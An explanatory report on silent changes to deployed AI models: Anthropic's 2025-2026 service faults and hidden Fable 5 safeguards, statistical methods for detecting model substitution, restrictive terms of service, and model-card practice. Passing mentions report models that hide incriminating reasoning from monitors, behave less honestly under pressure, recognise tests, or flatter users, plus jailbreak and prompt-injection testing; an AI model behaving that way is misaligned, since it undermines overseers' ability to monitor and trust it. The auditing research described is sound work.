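Users noticed the decline first, in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from ordinary complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month, when the reports grew more frequent. Its tests had missed the faults, in part because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had occurred. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the traffic.

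Anthropic fixed or reversed the changes on its own service between 2 and 16 September. It announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, according to *Model output quality* (2025), an incident record on its status page. It published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

The company then developed tests that better distinguished working systems from broken ones, and added a check for stray characters. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers and to develop better tools for investigating complaints. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. This repair could slightly change a model's output under the same identifier, and the company warned that in rare cases customers might benefit from readjusting one of their sampling settings.

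A customer who had pinned a snapshot had no protection against these faults, because they lay in the software that ran it.

### Two cases from 2026

The two sentences that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026 were the last of three changes that made the product worse that spring. On 4 March, the company had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits sometimes made the program look frozen. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product, but users found Claude Code less intelligent, and the company restored the higher setting on 7 April.

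The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Anthropic wanted to delete a model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume, but the software deleted earlier reasoning again on every later turn. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and it became forgetful and repetitive. Several human and automated reviews had missed the bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April.

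Anthropic published its account on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. It promised to test every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model, and to more gradually introduce any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. Its API had worked normally throughout, so anyone who had tested Opus 4.6 through the API to check the complaints would have found nothing wrong, even with good statistical methods.

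Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June caused a dispute over hidden safeguards. The company wanted to limit the model's help to rival developers of frontier models, for instance in designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal calculations to steer it, or attaching a small set of extra trained weights. With the last method, some requests for Fable 5 would in effect have gone to a different model.

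From its first day, Claude Fable 5 had a safeguard that could weaken an answer without any sign to the user. It was therefore not an update, and Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page document. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion".

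Anthropic apologized and reversed the policy within about two days. According to the changelog in its revised system card, dated 11 June, such requests now trigger a visible fallback to an Opus model, as do requests that set off the other new safeguards. The API by default blocks the request and returns a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction altogether.

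### One name at several hosts

One company can retire a model while another still offers it under the same name. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Abraham and Bucknall found a longer gap for Cohere's Command R. Cohere retired the March 2024 version in September 2025, but Bedrock continued to offer it until August 2026.

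Default filters can make a model behave differently across platforms even while all of them still sell it. Azure applies a filter by default, so a refusal rate that a researcher measures there may be wrong for OpenAI's own API, even if both run the same GPT-5 weights.

Precision is harder to compare, since most hosts do not disclose it. Of the seven that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI stated it for each model. Groq may run gpt-oss-120b at the same four-bit precision as Together AI, but customers cannot tell from what it publishes. Another host, Replicate, labels each version with a hash, a string of characters calculated from the files that changes whenever the files do. Customers can still request old versions by their hashes. Together AI and Replicate show that hosts can record such details, but doing so may be harder for a company like Anthropic, which runs each model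 on three kinds of hardware.

Faults can also differ by host. The routing error of August 2025 affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst, but it peaked at 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and affected fewer than 0.0004 per cent of requests on Google's cloud. The other two faults did not affect those platforms. Two customers using Sonnet 4 through different hosts at the time could therefore have given conflicting but accurate accounts of how it performed.

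### Reasons for not announcing a change

Developers change models without notice for several reasons. The simplest is that they do not know about the change, as with Anthropic's faults. Even then, a company can say that it is investigating complaints before it knows the cause. OpenAI did so on 27 October 2026 in a status notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). The first notice listed three parts of the API and promised an update. It was of limited use because it gave no cause and did not specify whether GPT-6.1 Sol's answers had become worse or only slower, but customers at least knew to be careful.

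Urgent safety fixes justify acting first and explaining later. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night, stopping to draft an announcement would have exposed people to harmful advice for longer. This justifies a delay of hours or days, and OpenAI published an explanation two days later. Live experiments also justify delaying disclosure until they end. OpenAI tries new versions on small groups of users, who might judge a model differently if they knew it was new.

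Security is the best reason to keep information about a change permanently secret, but it justifies withholding only the details. An exact description of what triggers a filter would help people evade it. The date of a change and the filter's general subject would help them much less, and Anthropic published the subjects of Fable 5's filters at launch. Anthropic defended the hidden safeguard by arguing that enforcement would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. That is a reason to restrict those developers, but not to prevent everyone else from knowing when the restriction applied to them. One could reply that a visible refusal prompts a determined rival to rephrase the request. Anthropic evidently accepted this risk, since it kept the restriction and made it visible.

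Developers replace old versions because of cost. FINOS notes that running several at once strains infrastructure. But a company can still announce the date it retires a version, as DeepSeek did with `deepseek-chat`.

The number of small adjustments is a more serious problem, because customers would soon stop reading a notice for each one. But this was a weak excuse in the case of GPT-4o, because OpenAI had combined the adjustments in one model before the launch, and one entry in its release notes would have been enough. For prompts, filters and routing rules that change often, a developer could regularly publish a dated list of changes, so customers would still learn about them, though with a delay.

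Someone would still have to decide what belongs in such a list. OpenAI expected its update to be subtle, and Anthropic regarded its change to the traffic on 29 August as routine, so a rule exempting changes the developer considers minor would have left out both. A complete log would have included them among a great many harmless entries. Outsiders could then have looked for a link between the complaints and Anthropic's change, though Anthropic's engineers, who had better records, did not see the link at first.

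## How outsiders detect a change that was not announced

Outsiders who suspect that a model has changed can rarely see its developer's records, so they usually have to send it prompts and study the answers. Their impressions of those answers are unreliable. In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse, which OpenAI denied. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more of the model's flaws now that the novelty had worn off. A test has to distinguish a change in the model from a shift in users' expectations and from the ordinary variation between answers.

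### Asking the same questions again

The simplest test is to put a fixed set of questions to a model, keep the answers and repeat the questions later. Tu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatLog*, did this with ChatGPT every day and every month, using questions from 21 existing benchmarks. The best-known study of this kind is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and its cheaper sibling GPT-3.5. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

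| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that passes its tests exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered at all | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The first version of the study did not include the third row, and many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that this confused behaviour with capability. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while cheap and frequent fine-tuning changes how it behaves. The June snapshot had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail the automatic check even though the code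 itself was correct more often than before.

The first version of the prime-number test used 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither could tell primes from composites.

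Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, and the March snapshot still did much better. The two results are compatible because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half are even. The March snapshot could identify even numbers when it followed the prompt's instruction to reason step by step. The June snapshot did not follow that instruction, and its replies averaged about four characters. Without the instruction, the scores were much closer, at 59.6 per cent for March and 51.0 per cent for June. Most of the drop therefore came from a change in how the model responded to an instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that this explanation does little to help a company whose product depended on the old response.

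Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI had publicly dated, so they could measure the change without first having to detect it. A more recent test by Kirgis and colleagues comes closer to detecting a silent update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that they tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an API name that OpenAI can point to a different model, and that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

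Average scores can also hide changes. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by only about four points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. Some of those differences would have occurred even if the model had stayed the same. When Chen and colleagues put the opinion questions to each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice, 2.8 per cent of the answers from the March version and 7.0 per cent from the June version differed between runs. Between the two versions, 27 per cent of the answers changed, well beyond that random variation. *A Calibrated Instrument* criticises earlier drift studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, because none of them states the smallest change it could have detected.

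### Sample size, false alarms and missed changes

The smallest change a tester can detect depends largely on how many answers they collect. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of a certain kind of question right, and an unannounced change lowers this to 70 per cent. A tester who knows the old rate asks new questions and reports a change if the number of correct answers is at or below a chosen limit.

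| Questions asked | Alarm at or below | False alarms if nothing changed | Missed if the rate fell to 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 15 correct | 37% | 24% |
| 20 | 14 correct | 20% | 42% |
| 100 | 75 correct | 13% | 11% |
| 400 | 300 correct | about 1% | about 1% |

With 20 questions, a stricter threshold for declaring a change reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. Asking more questions reduces both errors. Smaller changes require far more questions, and detecting a fall of one percentage point would take roughly a hundred times as many as detecting a fall of ten.

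Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high for continuous monitoring. A tester who ran the 400-question test every hour, or 8,760 times a year, could expect about 88 false alarms from a model that never changed.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A test based on scores needs questions with known answers, and it ignores every difference that does not affect the score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves. Their method works for any prompt and has four steps:

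1. Collect answers to the same prompts, at the same settings, from a reference copy of the model and from the service under test.
2. Calculate a distance between the two sets.
3. Mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two new sets and calculate the distance again. Repeat this, for example, 1,000 times.
4. Count how often a random division gives a distance at least as large as the original one. If this happens in fewer than, say, 5 per cent of cases, conclude that the service differs from the reference.

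The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, q and q′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average over all such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues found that a crude measure worked best, the number of positions at which both answers have the same token. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two service answers at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer at 11. Then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

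In simulations, the researchers asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and collected an average of ten answers per fragment. With 5 per cent false alarms allowed, the test detected a median of 77.4 per cent of the alterations they tried, which included lower numerical precision and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written). It was much worse at detecting the mildest alteration, rounding from 32 bits to 16.

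In the summer of 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 services at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, for their paper "Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" A service failed only if its answers differed from those of Meta's published weights run at 32-bit precision and also from those of the weights run at 16-bit precision. Eleven services failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. All of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

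This audit was possible because anyone can download Llama and run a reference copy. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so they have to compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. That comparison can show that something has changed, but not that the service ever ran the model it named.

### When the provider substitutes another model

Gao and colleagues tested services that had no reason to expect an audit. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well such tests work when a provider swaps in a cheaper model and tries to hide it. Most of the tests did badly. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's normal text from that of its 8-bit version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Scores on a broad knowledge test were almost the same, at 78.2 per cent for Llama 3 70B and 77.8 for its 8-bit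 version. When asked to identify themselves, models gave their family at best, and a system prompt could make them claim to be something else.

The equality test also performed worse than in Gao and colleagues' simulations. It detected fewer than 20 per cent of 8-bit substitutions on smaller models. It worked better on larger ones, but only if the provider substituted enough of the answers. When 20 per cent of answers came from the 8-bit version, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would have by chance. Such a test might well have missed the routing error in Claude Sonnet 4, which affected a smaller share of requests even at its worst. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

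These tests still catch some cruder cases. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the equality test to three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. At one, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from those of the official models on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a reseller, because the test covers only the prompts used.

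Cai and colleagues also sent 100 prompts, with random sampling switched off, to several services and to their own copies of two models. No service's answers exactly matched those from their copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Whether such a mismatch is a false alarm depends on what the tester wants to know. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which develops a cheaper test of resellers, counts an alarm as false only if the service runs the claimed model in the same configuration as the reference. A tester who wants to check only the weights would also have to count alarms caused by a different configuration as false.

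Cai and colleagues consider special hardware the most robust solution. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in an isolated area and let the customer verify which code and weights it contains. In the researchers' trial, this reduced total output by less than 3 per cent when the server handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15 per cent when it handled one. But the provider has to install the hardware and offer the check, so a customer cannot use this method if the company is unwilling.

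### Tests cheap enough to run every hour

Regular testing used to be expensive. DailyBench ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from much shorter answers. With each token, some services report the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave the leading candidates. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token and record these numbers. They repeat this several times in each of two periods, average the figures for each candidate token within each period, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They use the same random shuffling as Gao and colleagues to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

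The averaging is necessary because the numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because a server processes each request together with other people's. With averaging, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23 per cent of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported the probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes that requirement. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost equally likely. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model gives the same first token to most prompts every time, but on a border input the first token varies. A tiny change in the weights can break the near-tie. To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three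 times each and keep those whose answers differ between repeats. They record 50 answers to each as a reference and later collect a few more. A token that appears in one set but not the other suggests a change.

If k tokens are equally likely, and the tester collects n₁ reference answers and n₂ later ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With two equally likely tokens, 50 reference answers and three later ones, the false-alarm rate is 25 per cent, because the three later answers will all be the same a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore combined five prompts and measured how far the two sets of answers differed. Missed changes are a smaller problem if the model now always gives one of the two tokens, because the test would overlook this only if all 50 reference answers had happened to be that token.

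In the two papers, researchers measured accuracy on small models they had deliberately altered. A score of 1 means a method always rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for a year of hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the service must return | Accuracy | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 fixed algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
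| Model equality test | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last figure comes from the later paper, which used more models and a wider range of alterations, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

Both teams also monitored commercial services. The team using log probabilities checked 189 services hourly for up to several months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. They set a very high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed smaller changes. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models with downloadable weights, which are mostly hosted by companies other than their developers. The team found none on the 19 OpenAI services it followed. These results are better evidence about hosting companies than about the developers of the best-known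 models.

The researchers used border inputs to follow 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that on 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. In a wider search of 131 services, up to 78 per cent had usable border inputs, but the researchers had chosen cheap services, so the figure may not hold for others. The method also fails where a service hides the start of the model's reasoning, because the tester cannot see the first token.

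### What a detected difference leaves open

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. New weights, a revised system prompt and a different chip can all alter the probabilities of the first token. Outsiders could identify Together AI's redirect only because the company had published it. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly, but both it and Lambda said they could not share details.

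A statistically significant difference may be unimportant. One of the 37 suspected changes altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts numbers into text. Gao and colleagues compared the distances between services with the differences in their scores on programming problems and found only a moderate correlation, with distance explaining about 39 per cent of the variation in score differences. Such a test could have shown that GPT-4o's answers had changed in April 2025, but someone would still have had to read them to notice the flattery.

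The developer's intentions are even harder to infer. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token monitoring there impossible. The company may have wanted to stop such monitoring, or it may have had an ordinary technical reason, especially since its own API still accepted one-token requests.

A negative result can also be wrong. A test of the first token can miss a change that only shortens answers, and a provider that recognises the letter "x" as a test could treat it differently from other requests. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend using their cheap test as a first alarm that prompts a fuller investigation.

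### Terms of service that restrict testing

Testers may also face legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they examined had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Only Cohere explicitly banned it. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, had clauses against using their services to compete with them, which Abraham and Bucknall scored the same as an explicit ban.

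Cohere's API agreement of April 2025 prohibited access for benchmarking and for "monitoring its availability, performance or functionality". Taken literally, this would have barred a paying customer from checking whether the model had changed. The company's terms of July 2026 still forbid use "for the purpose of benchmarking or conducting competitive analysis". Cohere's *Usage Policy* allows limited exceptions to its own rules for research, but it is unclear whether these would also lift the ban in the terms.

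The clauses on competition are narrower. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* forbids customers from using output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products, with some exceptions. A university researcher who compares two sets of answers and publishes the result is not developing a model. A rival company that runs the same test is in a weaker position, because it might use the answers to improve its own product. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also prohibit attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, and a company objecting to an audit could argue that identifying the model behind a name is such an attempt.

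Abraham and Bucknall cite one case, between competitors, as evidence that developers might enforce such clauses against testers. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under a clause on competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows little about how a developer would treat an academic, and researchers have published tests of services run by OpenAI and xAI. Still, a tester without a legal department has to rely on the developer not to enforce the clauses, which is why Abraham and Bucknall want the law to protect testing in the public interest.

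## What developers publish about a new model

Outside tests reveal little about how a developer built a model or what its staff found before releasing it. For that information, people depend on a document the developer itself writes, usually called a model card or system card.

### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They hoped that having developers describe their models under the same headings would let users compare them on fairness as well as accuracy. The card has nine fields, which *“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) lists and *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains in more detail.

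| Field | What the developer describes |
| --- | --- |
| Model details | Release date, version, type, licence and whom to contact |
| Intended use | The tasks and users the model is for |
| Factors | Groups of people or conditions for which results may differ |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance |
| Evaluation data | The data used for testing |
| Training data | The data used for training |
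| Quantitative analyses | The results, broken down by the factors above |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseeable risks and what the developer did about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know |

The two sample cards in the original paper described a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Each program had one task, so it was fairly easy to say what it was for and who would suffer from its errors. A general language model has no single task, and its behaviour depends partly on the filters and instructions around it. Developers began to write system cards, which also cover those safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023.

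The purpose of the documents changed as well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) treats model cards and system cards as one kind of document, meant to report a developer's safety testing. Mitchell and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that work worse for some groups than others, whereas the typical risk is now that a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

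### Four documents from 2026

The table compares one document from each of four large developers. OpenAI's is the system card for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's covers both Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The others are Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The word count for Astra comes from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that condenses such documents into trading cards.

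| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 | Google: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Meta: Muse Spark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | About 28,000 words | At least 210 pages | About 2,000 words | At least 156 pages |
| Date | 3 September, day of release | 1 September, day of release | 13 August | 28 April, 20 days after launch |
| Safety topics include | Harmful requests, cybersecurity, monitoring | Weapons, cybersecurity, alignment, model welfare | Content policy, dangerous capabilities | Weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control |
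| Outside testers include | Gray Swan | METR | None named | Apollo Research |
| Training data | One sentence | Several sentences | Reference to an earlier card | No section of its own |

Meta was the only one of the four that clearly published late. It launched Muse Spark on 8 April (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). People used the model for almost three weeks before they could read that, without safeguards, it probably reached Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta has promised to use these reports to explain its release decisions and the limitations it is still working on, and that information is most useful on the day of release.

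Google's timing is harder to check because Google DeepMind's list of its cards, *Model cards*, gives one date per card, which may be the date of the latest update rather than the date the card first appeared. The list dates the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 2 September, the day the model came out. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced Google's most capable model on 30 September. The model's card is dated 13 October, the day a second post by Kavukcuoglu, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), announced that the model was open to everyone.

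The Gemini 3.7 Flash card is short partly because it refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card nine times, including for the architecture, training data and safety policies. This avoids repetition, but readers need both documents to understand one model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) in turn describes a model built on 3.7 Flash.

Google reports its automated safety results only as changes from the previous model. Gemini 3.7 Flash broke the content rules in text conversations more often than 3.6 Flash, by 1.17 percentage points, and wrongly refused borderline requests more often, by 0.84 points. The model card does not give either model's actual rate. An increase of 1.17 points would more than double a violation rate of 1 per cent but would be minor if the rate were already 20 per cent. Google says its reviewers found the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious.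 Readers cannot work out the rate by adding up the changes from card to card, because Google has revised the tests and warns against comparing results with those in earlier cards.

All four documents give little detail about training data, which had its own field in the original proposal. OpenAI writes that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Anthropic is more specific, listing public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also says that its web crawler follows site owners' instructions and does not enter password-protected pages. But it does not name the datasets or say how much of each it used.

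Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic states that it ran most of its evaluations itself, although METR, an independent evaluator, examined how much the model could speed up AI research. Gray Swan, a security company, worked with OpenAI to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack Astra. In its card, Google mentions specialist testers outside the team that developed the model, but no other organization. Google's longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing.

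The longer documents include unflattering results that outsiders would otherwise have had a hard time discovering. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told Meta that Muse Spark more often showed signs of knowing it was being tested than any other model Apollo had examined.

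Cards also change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three days in September. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because it had set up the test wrongly. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic corrected several charts that had labelled results for Fable as results for Mythos. Both companies put a dated list of revisions at the front of the card, so readers can find out what changed. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card says that Google may update it but has no such list.

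### Why scores on the same benchmark differ

In September 2026, Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards along with supporting pages, totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged 30,700 words. At 250 words a minute, a reader would need about two hours for a system card of average length and 32 hours for the whole collection. Even then, it would be difficult to rank the models, because some cards focus on capabilities and others on safety, and the number of numerical results ranges from a handful to dozens.

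Even when two model cards name the same benchmark, they may use different versions of it. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 85.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 14.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 3.0. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 uses Terminal-Bench 4.0. A news report that left out the version numbers could therefore make one model look far better than another even if every figure was correct.

Scores also depend on the tools and settings used in a test. On CharXiv, a test of reading complex charts, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 84.5 per cent without tools and 88.7 per cent with them. It is not always clear which setting caused a difference. Google's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash lists the older 3.7 Flash at 81.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the older model's own card lists 85.8 per cent. The newer model scored 90.8 per cent, which is an improvement of 9.2 points over the figure in the guide but only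 5.0 points over the one on the card.

The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. Meta's report cites OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 on CyScenarioBench, a test of complex cyberattacks. The model solved 5 of 11 scenarios (45 per cent) at least once, but succeeded in only 11 per cent of attempts on average. A developer could accurately present either figure as the score. Meta also notes that OpenAI did not disclose the number of attempts, and that Muse Spark was tested on a newer version with ten scenarios.

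Meta's figures for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, show how much a reader can correct for differences in testing. Meta reports 65.4 per cent for Muse Spark and 93.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, both for a single attempt. It took the second figure from Anthropic's system card and explains in a footnote that Anthropic used only 37 of the 40 exercises.

A score of 93.0 per cent on 37 exercises means Opus 4.6 solved about 34.4 of them. If it had failed all three missing exercises, its score on the full set would have been 34.4 ÷ 40, or 86.0 per cent. If it had solved all three, the score would have been 37.4 ÷ 40, or 93.5 per cent. Either way, Opus 4.6 would have stayed ahead, by between 20.6 and 28.1 points. This calculation does not account for differences in the tools or time that the two companies gave their models.

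A developer's own figures can also change from one report to the next. StrongREJECT v2 measures how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeed. Meta's April report gave Muse Spark a rate of 44.6 per cent. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gave the same model 25.2 per cent and its successor 0.5 per cent. The figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell between the two reports, from 81.7 to 51.0 per cent, so Meta probably changed the attacks or the scoring. The successor's improvement is large either way, but a reader who compared its July figure with the older model's April figure would overstate the improvement by almost 20 points.

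OpenAI gives a similar warning in the Astra card. The card's figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch, and OpenAI advises against comparing Astra's safety scores with those in earlier cards. Readers therefore can't track how OpenAI's models have changed over several years simply by comparing the cards.

Developers can have good reasons to change a benchmark. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A better model could hardly score higher, so developers need harder tests. Campsie and colleagues accept that a company may also have to invent a test for a new ability or risk. But when a developer replaces a test, readers cannot compare the new results with earlier ones unless the developer also runs the old models on the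 new test, as Meta did with several of its tests in July.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A model card can be long and still omit what a reader wants to know. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, tries to measure such gaps by scoring companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release.

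According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers gathered public information about ten companies for the first edition in October 2023, and let the companies contest their scores. For the second, in May 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Some of these reports contained information the companies had never published. The average score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100.

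The average fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, the latest. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and the use and effects of their models. Abraham and Bucknall also cite the 2025 edition as evidence that disclosure after release is one of the weakest areas.

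The researchers had added new indicators to the index, for example on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and had scored some companies for the first time, so the fall of 18 points does not mean that the same companies withdrew that much information. As with the benchmarks in the cards, a better test makes the old scores less comparable. The low scores for training data are still convincing, because they fit what OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote, or left out, in 2026.

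Safety results are more widely available. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine developers they examined publish numerical safety results, and six compare them between versions.

### The missing cards of 2025

In spring 2025, Google and OpenAI each released a prominent model without a model card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments, and had made similar promises before. On 2 April, a spokesperson told the magazine that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later.

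Google told TechCrunch that it regarded Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" release and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) earlier than that, on 16 April, 22 days after the release and while the model was still a preview. In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available.

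The April card called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". After Google released a new version on 6 May, a footnote in its model card *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* renamed the March model "Experimental (03-25)" and gave the name "Preview" to the new one. The same name therefore refers to different models in the two cards.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card.

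People could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and calling it experimental did not make it safer for them, although an experimental model may soon change and make a long report out of date. OpenAI was right that a model weaker than its developer's best is less likely to introduce a new danger, but that justifies leaving out the card only if the card's sole purpose is to report extreme risks. A company choosing GPT-4.1 for its own product also needed to know the model's intended uses and limits, which were part of the original proposal.

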